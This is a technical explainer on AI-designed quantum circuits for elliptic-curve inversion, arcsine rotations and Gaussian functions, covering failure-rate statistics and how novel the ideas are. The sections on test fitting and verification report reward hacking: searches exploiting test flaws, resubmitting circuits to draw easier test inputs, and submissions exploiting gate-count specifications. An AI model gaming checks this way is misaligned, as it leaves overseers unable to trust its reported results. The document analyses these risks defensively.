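The cutoff removes 57 rounds, or 9.7%, from each run of the inversion. In Luo and colleagues' design, inversion makes up 87% of the circuit. If its share of Claude's circuit is similar and each round takes about the same number of gates, inversion accounts for about 3.5 million of the circuit's 4.0 million Toffoli gates, and the removed rounds would have added about 370,000. On these assumptions, the cutoff saves around 8.5% of the gates in one point addition, or about 10 million gates over the 28 additions in a full attack.

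The saving in qubits is harder to estimate. A record of one bit per round would shrink by 57 qubits, but Claude's circuit recovers some branches without recording them, so it probably saves fewer. Together, the two savings lower the combined cost by 9% to 14%.

A counting argument shows that the cutoff could not go much lower. The parities of g over n rounds, together with the final sign of f, determine the starting pair (f, g), so at most 2ⁿ⁺¹ pairs can finish within n rounds. An odd modulus below 2²⁵⁶ and a smaller number can be paired in 2⁵¹⁰ ways, and about 81% of these pairs have no common factor. Covering nearly all of those takes at least 509 rounds. A particular prime might allow a lower cutoff than the average modulus, but reducing the cutoff from 590 to 533 already closes about 70% of the gap to 509.

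### What a pass says about the failure rate

A point-addition circuit passes if it fails on at most 20 of the evaluator's 100,000 sampled inputs. A circuit that fails on exactly 20 has an observed failure rate of one in 5,000, but its true rate could be higher. If the true rate were one in 3,440 (0.029%), samples would contain 29 failures on average, but 5% of them would contain 20 or fewer. That rate is therefore the 95% upper confidence limit for a circuit that just passes.

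The limit applies only to a single test, but an evolutionary search tests many candidates and keeps those that pass. A circuit with a true failure rate of one in 4,000 exceeds the allowance but passes about 19% of the time. If a search tried ten variants with that same failure rate on fresh samples, the chance that at least one passed would be 87%.

Failures also accumulate when an algorithm uses the routine repeatedly. A full attack needs 28 point additions with table look-ups, or 512 if it processes the multipliers one bit at a time without further shortcuts. The circuit that Long and colleagues adapted for table look-ups, listed in the table, succeeded on 99.809% of 100,000 random inputs.

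| Failure rate per addition | At least one failure in 28 additions | At least one failure in 512 additions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.020% (20 in 100,000) | 0.56% | 9.7% |
| 0.029% (upper limit for 20 in 100,000) | 0.81% | 13.8% |
| 0.191% (Long and colleagues) | 5.2% | 62% |

Long and colleagues account for failures by dividing their score by the success rate of one addition, which raises the score by 0.2%. If a failed addition means repeating the whole attack, the expected increase is about 5.5%.

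The percentages in the table give the share of the superposition that goes wrong, assuming that the points reaching each addition behave like random ones. Because the final answer depends on interference, a wrong share of δ can change the probability of a given result by up to about 2√δ, which is 15 percentage points for δ = 0.56%. This worst case would require the wrong parts to interfere in a coordinated way. Errors scattered at random should change the probability by an amount closer to δ.

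Both algorithms can tolerate occasional failures because their answers are easy to check. An attacker can multiply G by the proposed key and compare the result with the public key, and a user of DQI can count how many constraints a polynomial satisfies. If a run fails, they can run the circuit again. The same failure rate would be much too high for a routine that one calculation uses thousands of times. If a routine has a one in 5,000 chance of failing and a calculation uses it 5,000 times, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

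### Circuits fitted to the test

A more serious objection is that a search can be rewarded for exploiting flaws in its test, a problem known as reward hacking. Crichigno and Flammia (2026) warn of this in *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents*. They say it has already occurred in approximate circuits tuned to their test inputs, and cite the paper on ECDSA.Fail, the public point-addition challenge.

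ECDSA.Fail accepts a circuit only if it works on all 9,024 test inputs, but a participant can get a new set of inputs by making a trivial change to the circuit. A circuit that fails on one input in 2,000 has about a 1.1% chance of passing each test, so the participant would need about 90 attempts on average.

Claude's point-addition test is much harder to pass by luck. On fresh samples of 100,000 inputs, the same circuit would fail about 50 times on average, and it would stay within the limit of 20 failures only about once in 800,000 attempts. The rules also state the error allowance, so a circuit that gives up on some inputs isn't presented as exact. For modular inversion, the Lean proof also rules out a branch-recovery formula that works on the tested numbers only by chance.

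A larger sample gives less protection if a search reuses the same inputs, because the search could settle on a cutoff or a register length limit that happens to suit them. A circuit with 4 million gates is unlikely to contain special handling for 100,000 separate 256-bit inputs, so this tuning would more plausibly raise the true failure rate somewhat above the allowance than produce a circuit that works only on the test set.

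林 notes that the researchers' own tool produced the "OK" beside each published result. Outsiders can check these results by running the public code on new inputs. A circuit with the allowed failure rate should fail about 200 times in a million new tests, and a count far above that would show that the circuit had been tuned to the original test inputs.

Even fresh random inputs can miss cases that arise in the full algorithm. Long and colleagues describe look-up tables whose first entry is the curve's zero point, which the ordinary addition formula cannot handle and their evaluator filters out. An evenly distributed look-up in a table of 65,536 entries selects this point once in 65,536 times, so over 28 additions it affects about 0.04% of the superposition unless the designer handles it separately. This error is small compared with the other failures, but testing on ordinary points would not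 reveal it.

### Exact verification

Crichigno and Flammia avoid sampling by choosing problems that an ordinary computer can check completely. They gave agents built on Claude models three tasks from quantum simulation, each with its own kind of exact check.

The first task was to represent electrons with qubits. An encoding assigns two strings of elementary qubit operations to each site of a lattice, and it is valid exactly when reversing the order of any two strings changes the sign of their product. For the largest lattice, with 225 sites, the verifier checks all 101,025 pairs of strings with bit arithmetic. In the second task, agents scheduled interactions between qubits on a grid where only neighbours can interact. The verifier replays the schedule and checks that the right qubits are adjacent at each step. The third task was to build circuits with up to eight qubits. The verifier checks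 the phase on all 256 possible input strings and compares the circuit's effect on the bits with the target.

Because even an exact check can be wrong if its program has an error, each verifier was tested before any agent could compete. It had to handle a case with a known solution, reject deliberately broken solutions and, where possible, reproduce published results. In the third task, a broken solution revealed that the first draft of the verifier compared phases but not the final bits. It would have accepted circuits that skipped uncomputation and used half as many gates. Crichigno and Flammia corrected the error before recording any scores. They then froze each verifier and attached a digital fingerprint to it, so that any later change would invalidate all earlier scores.

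They report that no accepted solution exploited a flaw in a verifier. They did not keep rejected submissions, so they cannot say whether any agent tried.

The method works only where an exact check is fast enough to run. Eight qubits have 256 input strings, but there are about 2⁵¹² pairs of points on Bitcoin's curve. A test that required correctness on every input would also reject Claude's point-addition circuit, which by design fails on some of them. The circuit may fail on at most one input in 5,000, and checking that limit exactly would require counting the failures across all possible inputs.

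A formal proof of the kind Kohli describes could show that Claude's circuit gives the right answer whenever the inversion finishes within 533 rounds. Only the frequency of slower inputs would then need sampling, and an ordinary program could measure it by running divsteps directly, without simulating the quantum circuit. Such a program could try hundreds of millions of inputs, as Claude did for the decoder.

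## Redesigned circuits for rotations, Gaussian functions and the remaining tasks

Some circuits take inputs so short that an ordinary program can try every possible value. A 25-bit number between −1 and 1, for example, may have 16,777,217 possible values. Khattar and colleagues built a simulator that runs 60 billion instructions a second on one processor core, so it can test a circuit of 10,000 gates on all those values in about three seconds.

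Numerical functions are often this small. Claude reduced the combined resource use of two of them, 32-fold for the rotation in HHL, the algorithm for systems of linear equations, and 39-fold for a Gaussian function used in chemistry. It reduced the decoder's combined resource use about 12-fold.

### Dividing by an eigenvalue

HHL is named after its inventors, Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd. It solves Ax = b, where A is a known matrix and b a known vector. The result is a quantum state that encodes x in its amplitudes, according to the documentation of the quantum software company Classiq.

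The method relies on eigenvectors, the directions in which A only stretches or shrinks a vector. The factor of stretching is the eigenvalue λ. Take the equations

1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ = 1
0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ = 0

The eigenvectors of this matrix are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 2, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 1. The right-hand side (1, 0) is half of the first plus half of the second. Dividing each part by its eigenvalue gives the solution, a quarter of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1), which is (0.75, −0.25).

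HHL does the same with amplitudes. It first writes the eigenvalue of each part into a register. Quantum gates preserve total probability, so the circuit cannot simply divide an amplitude by λ. Instead it rotates a spare qubit by an angle θ that depends on λ:

|λ⟩|0⟩ → |λ⟩(√(1 − c²/λ²)|0⟩ + (c/λ)|1⟩), with θ = 2·arcsin(c/λ)

The constant c is at most the smallest eigenvalue. For eigenvalues 1 and 2 and c = 1, Wolfram Cloud's *Quantum Linear Solvers* gets angles of π and π/3, which give amplitudes of 1 and 1/2. The circuit then measures the spare qubit. If the result is 1, the state left is proportional to the solution; otherwise, the procedure starts again. In the example above, the chance of measuring 1 is 5/8.

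The arithmetic task is to compute θ from λ, so that each bit of θ can control a fixed rotation, and then to clear θ. Kohli notes that evaluating the arcsine often uses most of the resource-intensive gates in such a rotation.

The direct approach divides c by λ and then takes the arcsine, which requires two functions that each take many gates and a register to hold the quotient. A circuit can avoid the division by treating arcsin(c/λ) as a single function of λ and approximating it with a table of quadratics. When λ is much larger than c, the function is close to c/λ, and a quadratic fitted to c/λ on an interval of width λ/64 has a relative error of about one part in eight million, whatever the size of λ.

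林's account of the public code does not give the formulas behind Claude's HHL and Gaussian circuits. The single-function method above follows from the angle itself, and neither it nor the Gaussian calculation below is a reconstruction of Claude's design.

The difficulty of the HHL task depends partly on the range of c/λ in the specification. The arcsine has a slope of only 1.15 at 1/2, but the slope grows without limit towards 1, so a circuit that never has to handle values above 1/2 can be much simpler. A user can guarantee this by halving c, but that cuts the chance of success in the example from 5/8 to 5/32, so the whole algorithm would need more repetitions.

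It also matters whether the error limit is absolute or relative. An error of one millionth in the angle barely changes an amplitude near 1 but changes an amplitude of 0.001 by 0.05%.

### Two ways to compute an arcsine

Google DeepMind's November 2026 result concerns the arcsine itself, and here both the old and the new method are public. Kohli describes teams of agents, built on the language model Gemini 4, that designed a circuit for

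|y⟩|b⟩ → |y⟩|b + arcsin(y)⟩

Both registers hold 25 bits, 23 of them after the binary point. The error must not exceed 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ for any y from −1 to 1, and every scratch qubit must return to 0.

The baseline is a 2018 design by Häner, Roetteler and Svore. It approximates the arcsine by a cubic polynomial when y is at most 1/2. Larger values are too close to the steep end, so the design moves them with a half-angle identity:

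arcsin(y) = π/2 − 2·arcsin(√((1 − y)/2))

For y between 1/2 and 1, the square root of (1 − y)/2 lies between 0 and 1/2, where the cubic works well. With y = 0.9804, the square root of 0.0098 is 0.0989949, and its arcsine is 0.0991574. Subtracting twice that from π/2 gives 1.3724816 for the arcsine of y.

The identity is exact, but by Kohli's count the square root takes 75,536 of the baseline's 110,144 Toffoli gates, or 69%. The cubic takes 17,304, and running it in reverse takes another 17,304.

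The new circuit needs no square root. It works as follows:

1. It sets the sign aside, because arcsin(−y) = −arcsin(y).
2. It separates out y itself, writing arcsin(y) = y + r(y), and approximates only the remainder r.
3. It finds which of 440 intervals contains y, mainly by counting the zeros at the start of 1 − y in binary.
4. It looks up three coefficients for that interval and adds A + Bt + Ct² to the output, where t is the position of y within the interval.
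5. It erases the coefficients and undoes the steps that located the interval.

The intervals narrow towards 1, roughly in proportion to their distance from it. This compensates for the steepness, and the error of the fit even shrinks near 1.

For y = 0.9804, suppose that an interval starts at 0.98, so t = 0.0004. Near that point r(y) is approximately

0.3904615 + 4.025189t + 62.18037t²

which gives 0.3920815. Adding y gives 1.3724815. The error is about 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, inside the limit. These coefficients come from the derivatives of r at 0.98 and only illustrate the method. The actual circuit uses its own intervals and coefficients.

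Most of the work is unnecessary because t is small. The last term in the example adds only about 0.00001, which affects just the last seven bits of the answer, so the multiplication that produces it can use fewer bits. The baseline multiplies 35-bit numbers. Even for 25-bit numbers, schoolbook multiplication needs 625 AND operations before any additions, while one version of the new circuit computes the entire arcsine with 1,038 Toffoli gates.

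### What testing and proof each contributed

Like Claude, DeepMind's agents began with circuits that an ordinary computer can test. They used Lean, a proof checker, only after they had a good design. The table gives the T-gate count at each stage, counting each Toffoli gate as four T gates.

| Circuit | T gates | Qubits | Product | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, lower bound | 440,576 | 245 | 107.9 million | |
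| First stage, guided by tests | 4,884 | 102 | 498,168 | 217-fold |
| With Lean, still testable | 4,152 | 100 | 415,200 | 260-fold |
| With Lean, no longer testable | 3,698 | 100 | 369,800 | 292-fold |

The search had therefore achieved a 217-fold reduction before the agents used any formal proof. The last step, which depended on proof, gave a further 11% reduction.

That step changed how the circuit looks up its coefficients. Each coefficient bit is a fixed function of the interval number, and the circuit can compute it as an XOR of products of that number's bits, such as s₁s₂ XOR s₃s₄. With ordinary AND operations, r products take 4r T gates.

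The new block puts the coefficient qubit into an equal superposition of 0 and 1, writes the products into the relative phase of the two halves, and then makes the halves interfere, which leaves the correct bit. A block with r products takes 2r + 2 T gates, so two products take 6 instead of 8, and seven take 16 instead of 28. The circuit's 41 such blocks handle 256 products with 594 T gates, compared with 1,024 for separate ANDs.

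A tester that follows one string of bits for each input cannot check this block, because the block turns that string into a superposition of two. The Lean proof covers the block, the rest of the circuit and its resource counts. The proof for Claude's modular inversion covers only the mathematics.

A proof still depends on a sound specification. Kohli reports that some submissions across the project lowered the Toffoli gate count without improving the circuit, by exploiting how a specification counted the gates. The researchers and agents closed such loopholes by revising the specifications.

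### Comparing 292 with 32

The two tasks overlap but differ in input and range. DeepMind's circuit takes y and covers the whole range from −1 to 1, including the steep ends. The HHL rotation starts from λ and needs only the values of c/λ that can occur for the given matrix. Kohli mentions an earlier circuit, also designed by agents, for arcsin(c/X) on a restricted range, a description that fits Claude's HHL circuit. Using DeepMind's circuit in HHL would require a division first, so its count does not cover a complete HHL rotation.

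DeepMind multiplied qubits by T gates, while Gu and colleagues multiplied qubits by Toffoli gates. If two circuits use only Toffoli gates, both measures give the same ratio between them, because the factor of four between T and Toffoli counts cancels. This does not hold for the last DeepMind circuit, which has 594 T gates that do not belong to any Toffoli gate. Claude's evaluator would also reject that circuit, because its phase-based look-up uses operations outside the permitted set. It is therefore fairer to compare Claude's 32 with 260.

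DeepMind's specification requires the stated accuracy on every valid input, whereas 林 reports that Claude's tasks each have their own precision rules, some of which allow a few failures.

The two reductions, by factors of 260 and 32, are also measured against different baselines, so comparing them doesn't show which final circuit is better. Only running both on the same specification would show that.

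### The Gaussian function

Chemists often build the wave functions of electrons from Gaussian functions, which have the form e^(−x²) after scaling. A circuit must compute these functions in fixed-point arithmetic, where the binary point stays in one place. The obvious method squares x and then evaluates an exponential, so it requires one long multiplication before the harder step, the exponential. A general-purpose circuit can also approximate e^(−x²) directly with polynomials.

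The Gaussian is easier to approximate than the arcsine because it has no steep end. Its third derivative never exceeds 4 in magnitude, so a well-fitted quadratic on an interval of width h has an error of at most h³/48, or about 8 × 10⁻⁸ for h = 1/64. The table only needs to cover x from 0 to 4, because negative inputs give the same values as positive ones, and above 4 the function is below 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, so the circuit can return 0. A table of 256 quadratics is therefore enough for an accuracy of about one part in ten million, before rounding.

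Finding the right interval takes no gates. A number below 4 has two bits before the binary point, and those two bits together with the first six after it form the interval number.

Take x = 1.507. The direct method squares it to get 2.271049 and then evaluates e^(−2.271049), which is 0.1032039. In the table method, the leading eight bits select the interval that starts at 1.5, so t = 0.007. Using the derivatives at 1.5 again, the quadratic is

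0.1053992 − 0.3161977t + 0.3688973t²

This also gives 0.1032039. The squaring of x has gone, and both remaining multiplications involve a short t.

Wide intervals need fewer table entries but polynomials of higher degree, and each extra degree adds a multiplication. Looking up one of 256 entries takes about 256 Toffoli gates with a standard circuit, less than half of the 625 ANDs in a single 25-bit multiplication. A circuit can therefore use far fewer gates with a bigger table and a lower-degree polynomial. This tradeoff follows from textbook approximation theory, so a 39-fold reduction over a general-purpose Gaussian circuit would not by itself require new mathematics.

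### The other four tasks and the kinds of change

Gu and colleagues report fewer Toffoli gates and fewer qubits for all seven circuits. Anthropic says the improvement is "an order of magnitude or more" in some cases. The decoder, the HHL rotation and the Gaussian are enough to justify that description, so it does not indicate how much the other four circuits improved.

Changes to such circuits fall into a few kinds, which affect accuracy differently. The table uses Claude's inversion circuit and two of DeepMind's circuits as examples because the accounts of these circuits describe the individual changes.

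| Kind of change | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identity | Claude's inversion circuit works out some past branches from current values | It stores a shorter record |
| Better approximation | The arcsine circuit uses 440 quadratics | It needs no square root |
| Different order of work | The arcsine circuit adds the top 19 bits of A before computing the remaining coefficient bits | It does not hold all the coefficients at once |
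| Reuse of memory | The arcsine circuit clears those 19 bits and puts other coefficient bits in their place | It works with 50 scratch qubits |
| Storing instead of recomputing | A fusion simulation keeps the electrons' total momentum in 42 qubits | It uses 10% fewer T gates per step |

Using an exact identity, reordering operations or reusing memory does not change the function a circuit computes. Only a new approximation changes the numerical error, so comparisons have to check precision most carefully when a redesign introduces one.

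The fusion example does the reverse of branch recovery by storing a value to avoid recomputing it. The 42 qubits are about 1% of the simulation's 4,338, so a 10% reduction in gates easily justifies them. A record of several hundred qubits is much harder to justify in a 935-qubit circuit.

DeepMind's agents also redesigned numerical functions and table look-ups in circuits for chemistry. One such function is 1/r, which gives the electrical energy of two charges a distance r apart. The new circuit avoids multiplying to evaluate it. It computes r², rescales it to a number u between 0 and 1 within its interval, and picks one of four stored values at random, with odds that depend on u. A simple way to get suitable odds is to draw three random numbers and count how many are below u. The average of the chosen value is then

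c₀(1 − u)³ + 3c₁u(1 − u)² + 3c₂u²(1 − u) + c₃u³

This is a cubic polynomial in Bernstein form, and the circuit obtains it with comparisons and a look-up.

For r² between 1 and 2, the values 1, 0.8333, 0.7660 and 0.7071 give a reasonable fit. At r² = 1.5, u is 1/2 and the average is 0.813, against a true value of 0.816. Narrower intervals would reduce the error.

The same simulation follows 234 electrons and nuclei. To apply the force between two of them, the earlier design swapped their coordinates into fixed positions and back. The new design copies the coordinates into scratch qubits and erases the copies by measurement. Kohli reports that this change produced the largest single reduction in required resources, 34%. This erasure and the uncomputation of an AND by measurement are both exact, and both work because the original values are still available to correct the sign.

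The redesign also reduced the number of T gates needed for rotations. In a model of cytochrome P450, an enzyme that breaks down medicines, each step of the older circuit reads angles from a table into a 247-qubit register and uses them to perform 57 rotations. The new circuit gives each term of the energy its own qubit and sets only the chosen term's qubit to 1. Once those qubits are ready, it can produce the angles without T gates. This change and a similar look-up of the terms' weights account for over 95% of the T gates saved per step. An earlier paper considered the idea and found it slightly worse because of the extra qubits, but suggested mixing the two kinds of register.

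### How much a weak baseline can explain

Claude's evaluator checks that a new circuit meets its specification. A fair comparison also requires that the older circuit solved the same problem to the same precision and was a good design for its purpose.

Differences in precision probably cannot explain factors of 32 or 39. The work of schoolbook multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so a baseline with 35-bit numbers needs only about twice as many gates as one with 25-bit numbers. In DeepMind's comparison, the old circuit's error is around 10⁻⁶, about eight times the limit for the new one. A more accurate version would have needed more gates, so the difference in precision favoured the old circuit. Kohli also left some of the old circuit's qubits and gates out of the count, so the baseline is a lower bound.

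An outdated method in the baseline can explain much more of a reduction, as the square root in the 2018 design shows. Kohli points to a recent circuit that computes 1/√x with 7,735 Toffoli gates and 260 qubits, and estimates that using it could cut the resources the baseline needs by up to a factor of three. With the full factor of three, DeepMind's reduction would still be about 100-fold, instead of 292-fold.

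DeepMind used a stricter baseline for its enzyme calculation. The best published design had a product of T gates and qubits of 2.26 × 10¹². The researchers added recent improvements to that design, which roughly halved the product, and adjusted it slightly for the wider range of energies in their task. The new circuit is 2.49 times better than the resulting baseline of 1.09 × 10¹² and more than five times better than the original design.

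Claude achieved a 39-fold reduction for a Gaussian but none for elliptic-curve point addition. This difference may be due as much to the quality of the earlier circuits as to the difficulty of the two problems. More than a hundred people had competed to improve point addition by the time Claude's result appeared, and Claude's circuit did not beat their best on the combined resource measure. Fixed-point functions such as the Gaussian had attracted less competition of this kind.

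Khattar and colleagues at Google ran coding agents on three other routines (the inverse square root, the Reed–Solomon decoder, and the look-ups and rotations in chemistry) and found significant improvements over the published designs. This supports the view that an automated search with a fast test can beat many published circuits, whichever company's model is used.

The savings are still real. Someone who would otherwise have used the published Gaussian circuit can now use one with a combined cost 39 times lower. But that factor compares the new circuit with the published one, not with the best one an expert could have assembled from known parts in 2026.

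Stronger baselines are coming for some of these routines. Khattar and colleagues opened their three tasks to a public competition with $150,000 in prizes. They have published digital fingerprints of their own best circuits and plan to release the circuits, including a decoder for DQI, when the competition ends. The DQI decoder is one of Claude's eight tasks.

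## Which ideas were new and which were already known

A circuit can beat every published design by a wide margin without containing a new idea, because the improvement may come from an old idea that nobody had tried on that problem. Claude's ideas fall into four groups. Some may be new identities, meaning equations that nobody had published. Others are known algorithms applied in a new setting, new combinations of known tricks, or rediscoveries of ideas other people already had.

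Combining known techniques in a new way can be as valuable as new mathematics. In 2025 Gidney cut the estimated size of a quantum computer that could break 2048-bit RSA encryption from 20 million physical qubits to under one million. The design combined earlier techniques for arithmetic, clearing temporary values and error correction, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*.

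| Idea in Claude's circuits | Closest earlier work | Kind of novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Formula for recovering past divsteps | Recovery of quotients in quantum versions of Euclid's algorithm | Probably a new identity |
| Divsteps in a practical quantum circuit for numbers modulo a prime | A 2020 circuit for binary fields and reference circuits from September 2026 | Known algorithm in a new setting |
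| Recovering some branches, recording others and stopping early | Older ways of trading memory for gates | New combination |
| Limit of 590 rounds | A theorem from February 2026 | Rediscovery or reuse |
| Berlekamp–Massey algorithm inside DQI | The original DQI paper of 2024 | Rediscovery or reuse |
| Compact decoder with room for one exceptional value | The larger layout in the same 2024 paper | New combination |

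### Divsteps on quantum computers before October 2026

Gu and colleagues claim a "new reversible architecture for prime-field modular inversion" (a prime field is the set of whole numbers modulo a prime). They call divsteps "previously impractical for reversible integer arithmetic". Some earlier reversible circuits did exist, which is consistent with this wording.

Bernstein and Yang's 2019 method has one version for polynomials and another for integers. In 2020, Banegas, Bernstein, van Hoof and Lange used the polynomial version in quantum circuits for elliptic curves over binary fields, which are finite fields whose elements are bit strings. The DQI decoder also uses a field of this kind.

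The polynomial version is easier to work with than the integer version. Bernstein, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerating and verifying constant-time modular inversion* that the counter δ tracks the difference between known limits on the degrees of two polynomials. Dividing one polynomial by another whose degree is n lower corresponds to exactly 2n divsteps, so the total number of divsteps is easy to bound. For integers, δ is only a rough estimate of how much longer f is than g, and the bound is much harder to prove. Adding integers also produces carries, which need Toffoli gates. The 2020 circuits therefore did not provide a ready-made design for Bitcoin's curve, which uses integers modulo a 256-bit prime.

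Reversible divsteps for that prime also existed before Claude's result. In September 2026, participants in ECDSA.Fail, the public circuit-design challenge, published *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition*. The paper includes working reference circuits for "safegcd", another name for the divstep method, with full-width registers. The participants built them to compare their fast but slightly unreliable circuits with designs that have stronger guarantees of correctness. They did not try to make the reference circuits as small as possible, and they caution that an optimized reversible safegcd might do better.

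Gu and colleagues therefore cannot claim the first reversible divstep circuit over a large prime field, but the earlier work is consistent with their narrower claim that they made such a circuit practical.

It was also known by September that divsteps are attractive because they avoid comparing long numbers. ECDSA.Fail's ping-pong design avoids those comparisons in another way. Its inventors discuss its similarity to safegcd and claim only the way they organize the rounds and the replay as their own.

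Divsteps also have a higher bound on the number of rounds they need, which helps explain why quantum designers had not adopted them. According to Bernstein and colleagues, it is easy to prove that the older binary method, which compares the two numbers in every round, needs at most two rounds per bit, or 512 for 256-bit numbers. The original bound for divsteps was about 2.9 rounds per bit. Extra rounds require more gates, and also more memory if the circuit stores a record of every round.

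### Recovering a value from the result

The general strategy behind branch recovery is more than twenty years old. In point addition, the circuit calculates the slope λ of a line from the old point and then overwrites that point, so it needs another way to clear λ. The ECDSA.Fail participants credit Proos and Zalka, who published detailed circuits for elliptic curves in 2003, with an identity that solves this problem:

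λ = (y_R − y_A) / (x_R − x_A) = (y′ + y_A) / (x_A − x′)

The first fraction uses the old point (x_R, y_R), and the second uses the sum (x′, y′). In the earlier example modulo 11, adding (2, 2) to (7, 3) gave (6, 6), with a slope of 9. The second fraction gives the same slope, since (6 + 2)/(2 − 6) = −2, which is 9 modulo 11. The circuit can therefore recompute the slope from the result and clear the stored copy.

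Quantum versions of Euclid's algorithm also recover parts of a calculation's history from other values instead of keeping it all stored. Luo and colleagues' point-addition circuit can recompute each quotient from the coefficients, so it can clear the quotient soon after use. The ECDSA.Fail circuits also recover one early decision from a sign instead of storing it. Claude extended this strategy to divsteps.

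Much of the information needed for a divstep formula was public. The libsecp256k1 documentation describes the scaled coefficients whose lowest bits can reveal a swap. But ordinary software never has to run the rounds backwards, so its designers had little reason to look for rules that detect swaps from those bits.

The best evidence that Claude did not simply recall a published formula is Antipov's account of the search, in which Claude first tried rules that failed. A model that remembered the formula would probably not have done this. 林 also says the new contribution was making the divstep arithmetic reversible. Both are journalists summarizing the work, so their accounts are weaker evidence than a specialist's search of the literature would be. Still, no earlier statement of the divstep recovery formula has turned up, and the formula is the strongest candidate for a new identity among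 Claude's results.

Claude's decision to recover some branches and record others is an example of an older tradeoff between storing results and recomputing them. In 1989 Charles Bennett showed how a reversible computer can save memory by clearing intermediate results and computing them again later. Designers have since made many compromises between storing and recomputing. Using such a compromise for the branches of a divstep is a new combination, and how much it helps depends on the recovery formula.

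### The limit of 590 rounds

The 590-round limit in Claude's Lean proof was public at least eight months earlier. Bernstein and Yang's 2019 paper proved that 741 rounds suffice, and a later analysis lowered the number to 724. A February 2026 copy of libsecp256k1's documentation gives 590 for calculations that start with δ at 1/2 instead of 1.

In the same month Bernstein and colleagues published a general theorem. If f and g are at most 2ᵇ, g is not larger than f, and δ starts at 1/2, then g reaches 0 within

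⌈(9437b + 1) / 4096⌉ rounds

where the brackets mean rounding up. For b = 256, the fraction is about 589.8, so the limit is 590. They checked the proof with HOL Light, a proof checker similar to Lean.

Bernstein and colleagues give two reasons to consider a fractional starting value, and one comes from software testing. Programmers sometimes introduce deliberate errors into a program to see whether its tests catch them. In this case the tests missed a combination of three errors:

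1. The program swapped when δ was 0 or more, instead of only when it was positive.
2. After a swap it set δ to −δ instead of 1 − δ.
3. It started δ at 0 instead of 1.

The altered program passed the tests because it was correct. Adding 1/2 to its δ turns all three changes into the ordinary divstep with a starting value of 1/2. The altered program also finished in fewer rounds. An evolutionary search can make discoveries in a similar way, by changing a working program and keeping the changes that help.

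Proving the limit is harder than finding that fewer rounds seem to work. The proof method treats each pair (f, g) as a point in a plane and tracks a region that must contain the point after every round. For each possible δ, it keeps the convex hull of the possible positions, the smallest shape without dents that covers them. Once no region contains a pair of whole numbers with a nonzero g, every calculation has finished.

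The divstep project's website, gcd.cr.yp.to, has a computer-checked proof from January 2021 that 114 rounds suffice for 40-bit numbers when δ starts at 1. HOL Light took 20.2 hours to verify it. The 2026 theorem covers all lengths with a single proof. By then, formal proofs also covered complete divstep programs for ordinary computers, including one that O'Connor and Poelstra verified in 2025.

The 590-round limit was already known, whether Claude found its own proof of it or followed the published method. The part of the Lean file that deals with recovering branches is more likely to be new, because software that only runs forwards doesn't need to recover them.

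### Berlekamp–Massey and Euclid's algorithm

Claude's decoder uses the Berlekamp–Massey algorithm in place of Euclid's algorithm. Coding theorists have long known that the two are closely related, and in 1987 Dornstetter published a proof that they are equivalent, meaning each can be derived from the other.

The divstep counter offers a simple way to see the relation. When Berlekamp–Massey reads the syndrome s_k, it changes the length L of its prediction rule to k + 1 − L if the prediction was wrong and 2L is at most k. Define

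δ = k + 1 − 2L

The condition 2L ≤ k is then the same as δ > 0. If the length changes, the next value of the counter is

(k + 2) − 2(k + 1 − L) = 1 − δ

Otherwise L stays the same and the counter δ increases by 1. The divstep follows the same rules, but it tests whether g is odd instead of whether a prediction was wrong. The counter starts at 1, as in Bernstein and Yang's original version.

The table applies this to the two error patterns that earlier gave Euclid's algorithm quotients of different sizes.

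| Syndrome read | Error values 1 and 1: δ | Length changes | Error values 1 and 6: δ | Length changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | 1 | Yes | 1 | No |
| s₁ | 0 | No | 2 | Yes |
| s₂ | 1 | Yes | −1 | No |
| s₃ | 0 | No | 0 | No |
| After the last round | 1 | | 1 | |

For the second pattern, δ runs through 1, 2, −1, 0 and 1. Bernstein and colleagues give the same sequence for a polynomial division that lowers the degree by 2, and Euclid's algorithm makes exactly one such division on these syndromes. The first pattern runs through 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1, which corresponds to two divisions that each lower the degree by 1. (In general, the correspondence also requires reversing the order of the coefficients.)

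Claude's two best-documented redesigns both replace Euclid's variable divisions with a fixed number of small rounds controlled by the same kind of counter. Cryptographers had already developed such methods to keep running times from leaking secrets. Quantum circuits also need a fixed sequence of steps, so cryptographic software is a natural place to look for algorithms that suit them.

Even the use of Berlekamp–Massey in DQI had a precedent in the original 2024 DQI paper, but that version takes more qubits than the Euclid-based design and did not become standard. Khattar and colleagues still use Euclid's algorithm in the reference decoder they released on 22 October 2026, a week after Gu and colleagues posted their paper.

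For the decoder, Claude made the known alternative algorithm small enough to be worth using. The compact layout and the 19-qubit store for one exceptional value count as a new combination. Antipov reports the researchers' claim that Claude found new ways to construct calculations instead of making minor optimizations. That description fits the decoder's layout better than its choice of algorithm.

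### Shortcuts and testing methods

Letting circuits fail on rare inputs was an established practice before Claude used it. The ECDSA.Fail participants say that limits on the number of rounds, shorter comparisons and truncated arithmetic resemble earlier work by Google and Schrottenloher. Khattar and colleagues list much the same shortcuts, including dropping carry bits that rarely matter. Claude applied the limit on rounds to divsteps by stopping its inversion after 533 rounds, a number specific to this circuit.

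The evaluator's testing method also has a close precedent. In March 2026 a Google team defined "kickmix" circuits, a restricted family that an ordinary computer can test the way Claude's evaluator does. The team released a simulator and a testing program, and ECDSA.Fail built its competition on them. The evolutionary search also came from earlier systems, though applying it to these eight tasks was new.

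The evidence is weaker for the other circuits. Tables of polynomials could account for much of the saving in the HHL rotation and the Gaussian function, and they have been a standard method for computing numerical functions on quantum computers since at least 2018. There is too little public detail about the remaining four tasks to classify the ideas behind them.

### AlphaTensor-Quantum and the problem of recall

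An earlier AI system, AlphaTensor-Quantum, is a clearer case of rediscovery. *Quantum Circuit Optimization with AlphaTensor* (2024) introduced this Google DeepMind system, which reduces the number of T gates in a circuit. It represents part of the circuit as a three-dimensional array of numbers and tries to write that array as a sum of simple terms. Each term becomes one T gate, so a shorter sum means fewer T gates. Seven terms in the right pattern form one Toffoli gate.

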